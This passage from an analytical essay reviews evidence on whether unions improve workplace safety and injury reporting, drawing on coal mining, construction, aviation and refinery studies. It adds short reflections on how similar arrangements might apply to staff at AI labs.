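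Workforce age is another possible explanation. Survey data suggest that the median union miner was 51 in 2010, compared with about 45 for non-union miners. One review that Morantz cites found that younger workers have more non-fatal accidents and older workers more fatal ones. Age might help explain why union mines had fewer traumatic injuries, but it would make their lower number of deaths more surprising. The age gap changed little during the 1990s, however, while the gap in traumatic injuries grew a lot. Morantz had no mine-level data on age, experience or pay, and accepts that such factors could have biased the results.

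The evidence that unions increased injury reporting is strong. The evidence that they made mines safer is good but less secure, because it depends more on whether union and non-union mines were comparable.

### Why the benefit may have grown

If unions did make mines safer from the late 1990s, something must have changed since the 1970s. Morantz considers whether MSHA had begun to inspect union mines more intensively than others. It did, but the difference was greatest at small mines, while the safety benefit was greatest at large ones, so inspections alone don't explain the benefit.

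Alternatively, the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, might have accepted lower wages for safer mines. Median wages at union and non-union mines did converge in the 2000s. But union leaders told Morantz that the gap in benefits had widened over the same period. They also said that young miners, fewer of whom had grown up in mining towns, showed relatively little interest in safety, and one official said it had become "very difficult to organize on safety issues".

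The explanation Morantz finds most promising is that the union needed time to train people. After Rich Trumka became its president in 1982, the union spent more on training the members of each mine's safety committee. By the late 1980s and early 1990s, it was training its wider membership more systematically. An official told Morantz that it can "take a generation" to build a strong safety culture and enough experienced miners to teach newcomers. As Morantz says, the evidence is thin, and it relies partly on the union's own account. But the timing fits, since the reduction in traumatic injuries became clear about 15 years after Trumka's election.

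A union at an AI lab might not have 15 years, particularly if AI takes over much of the research before then. Many of its members would already know how to investigate a technical failure. They would still have to learn how to get managers to act on their findings, which the miners' union had been trying to do since 1890.

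## Evidence from other industries, and whether unions are the cause

Union coal mines in the United States recorded more injuries than non-union mines but had fewer deaths. If unions caused this pattern, something like it should appear in other dangerous workplaces, and to some extent it does. The evidence that unions increase reporting holds up fairly well outside mining, but the evidence that they prevent injuries gets weaker as researchers do more to rule out other explanations.

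### Nursing homes and a reporting rule

American nursing homes make it possible to study reporting separately from danger. Many of them must send injury data to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, even if they had no injuries, so failing to file breaks the rule however safe the home is.

*The Effect Of Labor Unions On Nursing Home Compliance* (Dean, McCallum and colleagues, 2023) examined whether nursing homes filed the workplace injury and illness reports that OSHA requires. The data covered 15,921 homes in 48 states between 2016 and 2021 (GW Today, *Study*). Two years after unionizing, homes were 31.1 percentage points more likely to file than non-union homes. In The American Prospect, the researchers call this a 78% increase over the industry's average compliance, which implies that about 40% of homes were filing. They estimate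 that another 2,361 homes would file if every home unionized.

That estimate assumes a union would have the same effect in homes where staff haven't formed one, but those homes may have tougher managers or less determined staff. The study also measured whether a home filed its figures, not whether they were complete or whether its injury rate fell. Still, an effect of 31 points is large, and differences in how dangerous the homes are can't easily explain it.

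The hospitals that kept harm events from the authorities show that legal reporting duties are weak when nobody checks compliance. A union at an AI lab could check, for example, whether the company sends its directors the quarterly summaries of employees' reports that California's SB 53 requires. If the company didn't, the union would only have to persuade management to obey an existing law rather than adopt a new policy.

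However, nursing assistants may need a union more than AI researchers do. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Unions in the United States improve worker safety and lower health inequality* (2022) argues that the threat of resignations does little to make employers improve safety, because many workers find it hard to quit. A senior researcher with an offer from a rival lab can quit more easily, though unvested stock may hold them back.

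### Builders in Ontario

Two studies of construction firms in Ontario come closest to repeating the coal result. *Protecting construction worker health and safety in Ontario, Canada* (Amick, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2015) matched lists of union contractors to workers' compensation claims from 2006 to 2012. It compared 5,797 union firms with 38,626 non-union firms, using the same kind of regression as Morantz's coal study. *Unionisation and injury risk in construction* (Robson, Landsman and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with claims from 2012 to 2018.

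The main distinction is between lost-time claims, for injuries that keep someone off work, and no-lost-time claims, for injuries that need treatment but no time off. The table shows how union firms differed from similar non-union firms, with 95% confidence intervals where the published abstract gives them.

| Type of claim | 2006–2012 | 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 13% more (9% to 18%) | – |
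| No lost time | 28% more (23% to 34%) | No significant difference |
| Lost time | 14% fewer (9% to 18%) | 25% fewer |
| Muscle and joint injuries | 8% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Critical or severe injuries | – | 16% fewer |

The 8% figure comes from Canadian Labour Reporter, and the later figures come from the Institute for Work & Health's *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates, study in ICI construction confirms* (2021).

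The earlier results suggest that unions both improve safety and increase reporting, but union firms might also be better at finding light duties for injured workers. Suppose a group of non-union firms has 60 no-lost-time claims and 40 lost-time claims. Based on the 2006–2012 differences, similar union firms would have about 77 no-lost-time claims and 34 lost-time claims. If those union firms had simply kept six injured people at work, that would explain the whole reduction in lost-time claims, even if no injuries had been prevented.

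The later results are harder to explain this way. With the same starting numbers, union firms would have about 60 no-lost-time claims and 30 lost-time claims, ten fewer lost-time claims than before the union difference is applied. If those ten had become no-lost-time claims, there should be about 70 of those, unless union firms also had fewer minor injuries. Critical injuries were also less common, and giving workers light duties can't make a critical injury count as a minor one. The follow-up is better evidence of a safety effect but, unlike the earlier results, doesn't show extra reporting of minor injuries.

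Union firms made up 9% of the follow-up's sample but employed 45% of its workers, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment for company size. Union firms with at least 50 workers had 44% fewer lost-time claims than non-union firms of that size, those with five to 49 workers had about 25% fewer, and those with fewer than five had no advantage. Morantz found a similar pattern in coal mines. In both studies, the union operations in the largest size group may be much larger than the non-union ones, so size could still explain part of the difference.

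The gap also varied widely by trade, from 25% in electrical work to 72% in industrial maintenance and repair. A union seems unlikely to prevent 72% of lost-time injuries by itself, so union and non-union maintenance firms probably differ in other ways, such as the sites they work on. Robson cautions that the study was not designed to find out why union firms had fewer claims. The Ontario Construction Secretariat, which represents the unionized part of the industry, paid for both studies.

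More recent evidence from Ontario adds little. In an online survey about safety in 2020, reported in *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* (Ferdosi, 2026), workers with union coverage more often reported visible ventilation and paid sick leave they could use. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey did not measure injuries.

### Do weaker unions mean more deaths?

Nearly all the older evidence about unions and deaths comes from coal mining. Donado (2013), in *Why Do Unionized Workers Have More Nonfatal Occupational Injuries?*, collected 43 estimates from 25 studies. Eleven of the estimates covered fatal injuries, and all but one of those came from coal mining. Unions were associated with fewer deaths in 10 of the 11, but only four of those 10 results were statistically significant. For non-fatal injuries, unions were associated with more injuries in 27 of 32 estimates,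 and 16 of the 27 were significant.

Zoorob (2018), in *Does 'right to work' imperil the right to health?*, studied workplace deaths across all industries in the 50 American states from 1992 to 2016, with one observation per state per year (1,250 in total). Zoorob compared each state with itself over time and removed changes common to all states, such as improvements in technology. When the share of workers in unions rose by one percentage point, deaths per worker fell by about 2.8%. Adjusting for each state's politics and mix of industries hardly changed this result.

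Something else might still have both weakened unions and made work more dangerous. To address this, Zoorob used "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that require workers to pay union fees, so workers can benefit from what a union negotiates without paying for it. Zoorob estimated that passing such a law lowered union membership by 2.85 percentage points, and that each point of the resulting drop raised the death rate by about 5%. Together, these estimates imply a 14.2% increase in deaths.

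This calculation works only if right-to-work laws affect deaths through unions and nothing else. A state that passes one may be turning more conservative, and might weaken other worker protections in the same years. The laws might also attract new factories, which would change the kind of work people do.

Zang, Hu and Wang (2024), in *Revisiting the Occupational Health Impact of the Right-to-Work Laws*, raised this objection and another about the statistical method. Zoorob's method, two-way fixed effects, assumes that a law has the same effect in every state and that the effect doesn't build up over time. Neither is likely, because Oklahoma passed its law in 2001 and Michigan in 2012, in quite different economies. They also tried a newer method, generalized synthetic control. It uses data from the 23 states that never passed a law to predict how many deaths the six states that passed one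 after 1992 would have had without it, then compares the prediction with the actual number.

This table converts their estimates into percentages and adds approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| States and years | Method | Change in deaths after a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, 1992–2016 | Older | 16% more | 5% to 29% more |
| All 50, 1992–2019 | Older | 10% more | 2% fewer to 24% more |
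| 29 states, 1992–2019 | Older | 16% more | 6% to 27% more |
| 29 states, 1992–2019 | Newer | 18% more | 17% fewer to 67% more |

Adding three years of data made the 50-state result statistically insignificant, even with the older method. Zang and colleagues describe the newer method's result as a null effect, but its central estimate is slightly higher than the older one. The newer estimate is more uncertain because the method allows for hidden trends in each state. Those trends were closely correlated with the passing of the laws, and six states are too few to separate the two. The state figures therefore can't show whether the laws led to many deaths or none.

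Zang and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Roland Zullo, which found no significant link between right-to-work laws and the death rate in construction. It did find that unions appeared to protect construction workers less in states with such laws.

A critic of Zoorob's study, quoted in ISHN's *Study links declining union strength to more workplace deaths*, pointed out that recorded non-fatal injuries and illnesses fell by 17% in Michigan and 18.6% in Indiana after both states passed right-to-work laws in 2012. Deaths rose in both states. The critic saw the fall in injuries as evidence against Zoorob, but it is roughly what we would expect if employers record fewer injuries when unions are weaker.

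Wunderly (2022), in *Studies of the Relationships Between Labor Unions, the Labor Environment, and Health*, found the same combination in state data from 1992 to 2018. After right-to-work laws, deaths rose slightly and recorded non-fatal injuries fell. This matches the coal mine results but fits poorly with those from Ontario. The fall was mainly in injuries that led to days away from work, which suggests that stronger unions go with more of these injuries, whereas union builders in Ontario had fewer claims for them. Whether people take time off depends on sick pay and how safe they feel taking it, as well as how badly they are hurt, so lost-time injuries are a less reliable measure of danger than deaths or amputations.

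### Union members who were interviewed at home

The usual explanation for the higher number of non-fatal injuries is that unions get more of them recorded. Donado tested this with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has interviewed the same group of Americans repeatedly since 1979. In nine rounds between 1988 and 2000, when they were in their twenties to early forties, the survey asked them whether they had had an injury or illness because of their work. The answers came from the workers, not their employers, so they could not be affected by a company leaving injuries off its records.

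Still, 10.5% of union members reported an injury since their last interview, compared with 5.5% of other workers. After adjustment for 44 characteristics of the workers and their jobs, members were 57% more likely to report an injury. The gap fell to 34% when Donado compared each person's years in a union with their years outside one, which removes the effect of any permanent trait, such as carelessness or a taste for risky work.

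The gap in reported injuries between union members and other workers didn't shrink for serious injuries. Union members were 70% more likely to report an injury that kept them off work for at least five days, and 47% more likely to report one that kept them off for at least 60. This is evidence against the explanation that members report more because unions teach them about hazards and so make them better at recognizing a work injury, since anyone would notice a serious one. But members may also find it easier to take time off for the same injury, as Donado acknowledges.

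Much of the remaining gap could come from changing jobs. Someone who leaves a union warehouse job for a non-union office job becomes less likely to get hurt, whatever the union did. When Donado looked only at people who stayed with the same employer, union members' added chance of injury fell from 2.0 to 1.3 percentage points and was significant only at the 10% level. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 points lower for union members to 2.9 points higher. Even within one company, a promotion from the shop floor to management can take someone out of both the union and dangerous work. Among manual workers who stayed with their employer, the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

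These results rely on only 2,225 cases in which someone joined or left a union without changing employer, and people sometimes misreport their membership. Such errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is, so they might explain part of the fall.

Donado also considered whether unions trade safety for higher pay, as some of the historians mentioned earlier believe. Adjusting for wages barely changed the gap, which is weak evidence against this idea. Members may instead take more risks because union safety measures make them feel protected, as some drivers may go faster when they wear a seat belt. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't distinguish it from the others.

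Unions might also turn some deaths into injuries, as when a harness saves a worker who still breaks a leg, but this can explain almost none of the gap. The United States had about 850 non-fatal injuries for every workplace death, so even if unions turned 40% of deaths into injuries, injuries would rise by only about 0.05%.

Donado concludes that unions have at best an insignificant effect in reducing non-fatal injuries. This seriously weakens the claim that better reporting explains all the extra injuries on union records, though the survey has no data on deaths.

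British research offers supporters little evidence either. In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) examined step by step the most influential analysis of worker representation and injuries in British manufacturing. They argued that some who cited it had misinterpreted it and that its findings might not be reliable.

### Why union workplaces may differ from the start

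The union mines in Morantz's coal study might have been more or less dangerous than the nonunion mines before they unionized. This selection effect could hide a real safety benefit of unions or make one appear where there is none.

If danger encourages people to organize, unions can appear to raise injuries even when they reduce them. For example, 100 dangerous factories might have ten injuries per 100 workers each year without a union, and 100 safer ones might have four. Suppose 80 of the dangerous factories and 20 of the safer ones unionize, and a union prevents 20% of injuries wherever it exists. The union factories would then average 7.0 injuries per 100 workers and the others 5.2, so unions would appear to raise injuries by 35%.

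Now suppose the safer factories are also better run, so they and their unions survive longer. If 80 of the safer factories and 20 of the dangerous ones had a union, injuries would average 4.2 at unionized factories and 8.8 at the others. Unions would appear to prevent more than half of all injuries, although the true effect is still 20%.

There is some evidence for both kinds of selection. Union members in Donado's survey rated their jobs as more dangerous than other workers did, and adjusting for these ratings reduced the 1988 gap in injuries from 4.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2017), in *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety*, found that inspections prompted by employees' complaints became more common at American factories in the years before a union vote. But the rate of serious accidents was fairly stable over those years, so the complaints may have come partly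 from staff who were already organizing.

Factories also close often enough for survival to matter. Only 56.5% of those in the 2017 study still existed five years after the vote. Factories where the union won closed slightly more often than those where it lost, which doesn't suggest that unions are concentrated at the most stable firms. But that comparison covers new unions, whereas many union workplaces have stayed open with their unions for decades.

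As with the coal mines, statistical adjustments and comparisons over time reduce the problem of selection without eliminating it.

### Votes that barely passed

American workers usually get a union by voting for one. Organizers first have to show that at least 30% of the staff in a proposed group support holding a vote. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, then runs a secret ballot, and the union wins if it gets more than half of the votes.

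Regression discontinuity uses the sharp cut-off at 50% by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won the vote with workplaces where it narrowly lost. A factory where 90% of workers vote for a union probably differs a lot from one where 10% do. But a factory where 51 of 100 workers vote for it should be very similar to one where 49 do, because two people changing their minds could have reversed either result. Sojourner and Yang used this method in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* to study how a union affects the enforcement of safety laws.

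Suppose that workers in more dangerous factories are more likely to vote for a union, and that a union prevents one injury per 100 workers each year.

| Share voting for the union | Injuries per 100 workers without a union | Does the union win? | Injuries after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0 | No | 4.0 |
| 49% | 5.9 | No | 5.9 |
| 51% | 6.1 | Yes | 5.1 |
| 70% | 8.0 | Yes | 7.0 |

Someone who compared the factories with 70% and 30% support would conclude that unions cause three extra injuries per 100 workers. Comparing the two close votes gives a reduction of 0.8, which is near the true figure of one. With real data, researchers need many close votes, because any single factory can have a good or bad year by chance. They also have to check that neither side can control which way close votes go. In the 2017 study, the number of elections did not jump noticeably just above or just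 below 50%.

*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) applied this comparison to workplace accidents and found that winning a union had no detectable effect on the average accident rate. It did lower rates in the part of the distribution below two cases per 100 full-time workers a year, mostly in manufacturing and in larger groups of workers. The results were inconclusive where accident rates were highest.

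This result is much weaker than the correlations suggest. If a union reduced accidents by the 25% found in Ontario's lost-time claims, we might expect the average to show some reduction. The average doesn't show the extra non-fatal injuries found in most of the older studies either, so selection probably explains part of those too. The reduction at the bottom of the range is encouraging, but it concerns workplaces that, unlike coal mines and building sites, had few recorded accidents to begin with.

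### What close votes can't show

Comparing workplaces where the union vote was close deals with selection, but not with changes in reporting. Suppose a factory has 100 accidents a year and records 60 of them. A union then prevents 20 accidents and persuades the company to record 75% of the remaining 80, which is still 60. An average effect of zero on recorded accidents could therefore mean that unions changed nothing, or that they made factories safer and records more complete. Studying only deaths would avoid this problem, but deaths are so rare that a sample of close votes would contain very few.

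Employers may also make a workplace safer just because a union almost won. The 2017 study tracked the rate of accidents serious enough to cause time off, restricted duties or a transfer at manufacturers where workers voted on unionizing between 1999 and 2010. The rate fell from 8.76 per 100 workers in the year of the vote to 5.67 five years later where the union won, and from 8.07 to 5.49 where it lost. Li and colleagues think the threat of a union was enough to make employers act. If they are right, comparing the two groups misses most of the benefit, because workplaces where the union lost benefited too.

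But the 2017 study included only factories that held a vote. Accident rates might also have fallen at other factories, for reasons unrelated to unions. The serious accident rate had been stable before the votes, which makes this less likely, but the broader rate, which includes injuries that needed only medical treatment, was already falling. The threat explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. A lab that improved its safety reporting to discourage a union would be an example of it.

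A union that wins a vote also still has to negotiate a contract. In the 2017 study, government records showed a formal notice of bargaining in the year of the vote at only 39% of the factories where the union won, though the records were matched imperfectly and the true share may be higher. If a contract prevented 20% of accidents and only half the winning factories got one, the average reduction across all the winning factories would be 10%, which is harder to detect. The miners' union may have taken 15 years to train enough people to improve safety, and a study that follows factories for five years would miss such a slow change.

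Finally, a union that wins by one vote has almost half the workforce against it. In Li and colleagues' economic model, a union's bargaining power grows with its share of the vote, so a union with 51% support is weaker than one with 90%. Evidence from close votes shows what weaker unions achieve. A union with bare majority support might have particularly little influence over safety at an AI lab, where management could afford to offer individual researchers more money to stay out of a dispute.

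## Whether unions get reported hazards fixed

Better reporting doesn't prevent accidents if the employer doesn't fix the hazards that workers report. Before a 2010 disaster at the Tesoro oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, workers had noted 31 near misses, events that could have hurt someone but didn't. The employer addressed none of them, according to *Employee involvement* (2026), from the workplace safety program at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA LOSH).

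Comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote with those where it narrowly lost shows whether a union changes what happens after someone complains, but not clearly whether unions prevent accidents. A union can call in a government inspector or defend workers who stop the job. In aviation and oil refining, unions also help run the reporting systems.

### Calling in an inspector

American private-sector workers can ask OSHA to inspect their workplace. If OSHA sends an inspector, a workers' representative can join the inspection, attend the meetings before and after it, and take part in any later legal proceedings. An inspector who finds a violation can issue a citation, which sets a deadline for correcting the problem and often carries a fine.

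The representative is useful because an inspector who is new to a factory depends on whoever shows them round. A manager may not mention which machine workers complain about most, or that a supervisor switched it off that morning.

*Enforcing OSHA*, by the economist David Weil (1991), compared union and non-union manufacturing workplaces using records from 1985. Enforcement was much stricter at the union workplaces, which were more likely to be inspected and to have a workers' representative present during the inspection. Violations and penalties also differed widely between the two groups. But dangerous factories may attract both unions and inspectors, which could explain some of these differences.

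Sojourner and Yang dealt with this problem by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote with those where it narrowly lost. They linked 31,052 workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009 to OSHA's records up to 2011. The table shows what changed when the union won. The first interval is as published, and the others are converted from published figures into the units shown.

| Outcome | Effect of winning the vote | 95% interval |
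|---|---|---|
| OSHA inspections | 7.2 more per 1,000 workplaces a year | 0.6 to 13.9 more |
| Inspections with a union representative present | 27 percentage points more | 20 to 34 points more |
| Violations cited | 2.2 more per 100 workplaces a year | 0.3 to 4.1 more |
| Penalties | $139 more per workplace a year | $5 less to $283 more |

All the additional inspections came from complaints. The number of inspections OSHA scheduled itself, which a union shouldn't affect, hardly changed. The additional complaints don't seem to have been frivolous, because inspectors were about as likely to find a violation where the union had won as where it had lost. When inspectors did find violations, they may have found more of them, or more serious ones, where the union had won, though that result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

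The effect is large in proportion but small in absolute terms. Workplaces in the study had about 30 inspections per 1,000 a year, so an average workplace would be inspected once every 33 years. With a union, it would be inspected about once every 27 years. The effect of an established union may be larger, since only about half the unions that win a vote ever sign a first contract. If the whole increase came from unions that signed one, their workplaces had about 14 more inspections per 1,000 a year.

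One statistical check failed because the number of elections jumped at the 50% mark, so employers or unions may have tipped some of the closest votes. Two findings reduce this concern. Workplaces on either side of the mark looked alike before the vote, and the results were similar without the very closest elections.

Sojourner and Yang found that unions had no significant effect on injuries. They put little weight on that result, because OSHA's enforcement records leave out most workplace deaths and unions might increase how many injuries get recorded. Their study is good evidence that unions bring in inspectors and get violations cited, but not that they make workers safer.

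In 1991, Oregon began requiring workplaces to have safety committees, an attempt to strengthen safety enforcement without relying on unions. Weil (1999), in *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor*, compared inspection records from the two years before and the two years after the change. Enforcement strengthened considerably at union workplaces but only slightly at non-union ones. The committees seem to have worked best where workers already had a union that could use them.

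### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. They had no union, according to ISHN's *Union calls Upper Big Branch mine disaster industrial homicide*.

MSHA, the federal mine safety agency, found that a cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays had probably ignited methane that poor ventilation had allowed to build up. The burning gas then set off coal dust, and the explosion killed miners as far as 5,000 feet away. Mines normally keep coal dust from exploding by covering it with powdered rock, which doesn't burn, but Massey had applied far too little.

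Many people had reported the dust in the Upper Big Branch mine before the explosion there. McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011), in *Upper Big Branch*, an independent investigation for the state's governor, found that the company completed only 11% of the rock dustings requested in the ten days before the explosion. It had assigned two men to dust the whole mine, part-time and with faulty equipment. Doubling the number of requests would probably have achieved nothing, because the crew was already so far behind. Enough workers to do half of the jobs already requested would have completed more than four times as many as the crew did.

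MSHA found that the company also recorded some other hazards only in internal production books, not in the official book that inspectors and miners could read. When inspectors arrived, staff warned the crews underground, who could then fix or conceal problems before the inspectors reached them. In 2009 the mine had twice as many accidents as the company reported.

Managers punished or pressured people who stopped production. The foreman Brian Collins once stopped his crew's work for about an hour because of inadequate ventilation. The next day, according to McAteer and colleagues, a company vice president suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Another foreman, Dean Jones, who died in the explosion, had told his wife that after he shut down his section for lack of air, the president of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine sent him a message to "get it in the coal".

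Federal law protected miners who reported hazards, and MSHA had a free hotline that took anonymous complaints. In the roughly four years before the explosion at Upper Big Branch, the hotline received no complaints about conditions underground there. The company had its own hotline, but miners testified that they were afraid to use it.

Some miners also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Massey offered higher pay and bonuses to miners who agreed to stay for three years. Those who left early, or whom the company dismissed for reasons such as poor performance, had to repay all the extra money, including the part that had gone to tax. A miner who received an extra $20,000 and kept $15,000 after tax would owe $5,000 more than they had taken home. The agreement also barred them from working at a competitor's mine within 90 miles. Unvested stock puts similar pressure on lab employees, although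 losing it doesn't leave them in debt.

A union could have challenged Collins's suspension through a grievance. Its safety committee could have asked every week why nobody had dusted the mine, and its representative could have told inspectors about the warnings that crews received. The union would still have needed a regulator willing to act. McAteer and colleagues found that MSHA did not use all its powers, and that West Virginia's mine safety agency failed too. Massey also contested its penalties, and by 2011 it had paid only about a third of the nearly $2 million that MSHA proposed for the mine between 2000 and 2009.

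The consequences became serious only after the miners had died. The Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause* announced a $10.8 million fine and listed intimidation among the root causes of the explosion. The United Mine Workers represented miners in the federal investigation, which mine safety law allowed even though the mine had no union contract.

The Upper Big Branch disaster shows that workers can have a legal right to report, a hotline and a long list of known hazards, and still get almost nothing fixed. It doesn't show that a union would have prevented the explosion. Investigators studied the mine because it exploded, and didn't compare it with similar union mines or with the many non-union mines that never had a disaster. Miners die in union mines too, and Massey's managers might have neglected safety whether or not their workers organized.

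### How pilots report their own mistakes

US airlines have reporting programs in which a union, the company and the regulator decide together what to do about each report. American Airlines started the first of these Aviation Safety Action Programs, or ASAPs, in 1994. By the end of 2008, there were nearly 170 at more than 70 companies, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). The current rules are in *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), published by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

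Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction from air traffic control and climbs above the assigned altitude. No other aircraft is nearby, so the pilot could keep quiet. Instead, the pilot files a report with the airline's program manager, who passes it to a committee. The committee has one member from the airline, one from the pilots' union or another employee group, and one from the FAA.

The committee decides whether to accept the report. It rejects reports of reckless or deliberate violations and any involving crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification. All three members must agree on a decision each can accept, even if it isn't their first choice. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides.

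If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the pilot. The airline can't use the report to discipline the pilot either, but it can act on evidence from another source, such as a complaint from air traffic control.

The committee then investigates and recommends a remedy. It might recommend more training for the pilot, who loses the program's protection if they don't complete it. If the problem is a confusing checklist, the committee sends a recommendation to the relevant department at the airline. The airline can adopt, change or refuse it. If the airline refuses, the program manager records the recommendation and the reason for the refusal in a database. Every year the committee checks whether earlier remedies worked and whether the airline has since undone them.

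Neither the union nor the FAA can use an ASAP to force the airline to fix a systemic problem, though the FAA keeps its ordinary legal powers. But the airline has to give a reason for refusing, which both the union and the FAA can see. At Upper Big Branch, the company could simply not act on a request.

The evidence that these programs lead to repairs is mixed. A 2009 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action*, described ASAPs as highly beneficial to the airlines. But it also found that the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude and misusing checklists, and the same proposed improvements appeared in reports from one quarter to the next. Repeated reports of one problem may not mean that a program is ineffective, as the auditors thought, because even excellent training won't stop every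 pilot from making a common mistake, and a successful program encourages pilots to report it. Counting how often each mistake occurred per flight would have helped, but the FAA's quarterly reports generally gave the number of submissions and not what they were about.

The audit began after a contract mechanic was killed in El Paso in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots asked for the accident to be handled under their airline's ASAP, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's member on the committee had once been a pilot at the same airline, and later gave the airline confidential information about a complaint over the decision. The pilots received warning letters. The auditors worried that some committees treated the program as an amnesty. A system run jointly by a company, a union and a friendly regulator can end up protecting its own members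 at the expense of people outside it, such as this contract mechanic.

### When the pilots' programs lapsed

Joint programs stop working if one side withdraws. Delta's pilots left their ASAP in December 2006, and the pilots' programs at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. At the time, each program expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it.

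Both sides said they supported the programs, but they disagreed about discipline. The pilots' union at American accused the airline of using the program to punish captains for accidental mistakes, and wanted stronger job protection for pilots who reported errors, according to NBC DFW. The 2009 audit found that pilots and airlines disagreed over whether an airline could punish someone for a reported mistake if it had also learned of the mistake another way. Many pilots also saw extra training or flight tests as punishment, according to their union. If the unions had got everything they wanted, some pilots who needed more training might not have received it.

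Delta and its pilots agreed to restore their program in January 2009, and American and its union followed in March. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called American's the last of the big programs to return. The foundation and others had estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary reporting would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The foundation campaigned for these programs, so the figure may be too high, but even a much smaller loss would give both sides a strong reason to restore the programs.

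People in the industry disagreed about the renewal rule. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, told AeroSafety World that the problems would probably never have arisen without it. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal because the programs depend on trust, which people have to rebuild when managers change. The FAA has since made the programs ongoing, with a review every two years, though any party can still withdraw at any time.

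The right to withdraw gives the union a way to defend the promise that reports won't lead to punishment, and pilots would probably file fewer reports if they stopped believing that promise. But withdrawing can also cut off reports about hazards unrelated to the dispute, and at Delta the program was suspended for more than two years.

Lawsuits can also threaten a program's confidentiality. In 2006 a Comair jet crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway, killing 49 people. In the lawsuits that followed, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports. Congress had not passed a law to keep such reports confidential in court. A lab that kept a detailed file of its staff's mistakes could face the same demand if it were sued.

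### The refinery workers' program

The United Steelworkers, which represents workers at many American oil refineries, developed the Triangle of Prevention, a program for investigating near misses. Companies that join agree not to discipline anyone for reporting a near miss or being involved in one, according to the union's *Worker-Driven Triangle of Prevention Program Helps Improve Workplace Health and Safety*. Everyone at the plant, including managers, gets eight hours of training at the start and four more every year. Some workers also learn to lead investigations.

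After a report, workers and managers investigate the underlying cause together, recommend a solution and track whether anyone carries it out. They classify the cause using seven "systems of safety", which include design, maintenance, warning devices, training and protective equipment. This encourages them to look beyond the person who made the mistake. For example, if a worker opens the wrong valve, telling them to be more careful may help only briefly, while redesigning the valve protects everyone who uses it afterwards.

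In one case from the United Steelworkers' *Two Unique Triangle of Prevention Sites, Two Different Awards*, a union member watched a safety video and realized that their own plant had the hazard it showed. A team of trained workers and staff investigated it as a near miss and corrected the design as the video recommended, before anyone was hurt. Even the plant manager files near-miss reports there, according to one participant.

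*Triangle of prevention* (McQuiston, Cable and colleagues, 2012) also describes the program as successful. But this is the union's assessment of a program it created and runs. A better test would be whether accidents fell more at refineries after they joined the program than at similar refineries that didn't join, though the companies that join may already be more careful.

A survey of unionized refineries gives less reason for optimism. *The State of Process Safety in the Unionized U.S. Oil Refining Industry* (McQuiston, 2007) reports a survey of local union leaders about four conditions that had contributed to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, including failed alarms, unprotected buildings near dangerous equipment, and vents that release material into the open air. The survey covered 51 refineries with 49% of American refining capacity, and 90% of the refineries had at least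 one of the four conditions.

These refineries all had unions, whose leaders knew about the hazards and reported them in a survey. The leaders had some reason to emphasize problems, and refineries without unions might have been worse. Still, having a union was not enough to remove well-known hazards.

The type of hazard may explain part of this. Workers and local managers can change a procedure or repair an alarm themselves. Moving a building or replacing a vent system can be expensive, may require a shutdown, and often needs approval from executives far from the plant. A local union can document a hazard that needs this kind of fix every month without reaching anyone who can pay for it.

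AI labs could have the same problem. A team could probably fix a mislabelled dashboard or restrict an agent's internet access on its own, but top executives would have to approve delaying a release or giving up computing power to monitor every training run. A staff organization that dealt only with the human resources department would be in a weaker position than a refinery union, which can at least speak to the plant manager.

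### What AI labs have and lack

Some of the arrangements that helped in these industries already have partial equivalents at AI labs.

| What helped elsewhere | What AI labs have |
|---|---|
| A regulator that workers can call in to inspect | Some employees can report to California's attorney general, but SB 53 doesn't create an inspection system |
| A workers' representative who accompanies the inspector | SB 53 gives staff no such right |
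| Protection for people who report their own honest mistakes | SB 53 protects reports of serious dangers and legal breaches, but doesn't promise to excuse the reporter's own mistakes |
| A written reason for refusing a repair, which staff and outsiders can see | Large developers must update the person who filed a report every month and their directors every quarter |

Embedded assessors partly fill the first gap, but they can't order a repair. The fourth row would be the easiest to improve. A lab could show each recommendation it refused, and its reason for refusing, to its assessors and to a staff representative who had agreed to keep them confidential. Six months later, the representative could check whether the reason still held.

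The inspection studies mainly show that workers make little use of their rights when nobody helps them. SB 53 gives some lab employees a way to complain, but that may not be enough, since miners at Upper Big Branch also had a hotline. If labs resemble other American workplaces, an organization that explained the law and helped people file reports would help even without a union contract. But labs may differ from those workplaces, because a well-known researcher has less to fear than a miner and can often reach the chief executive directly.

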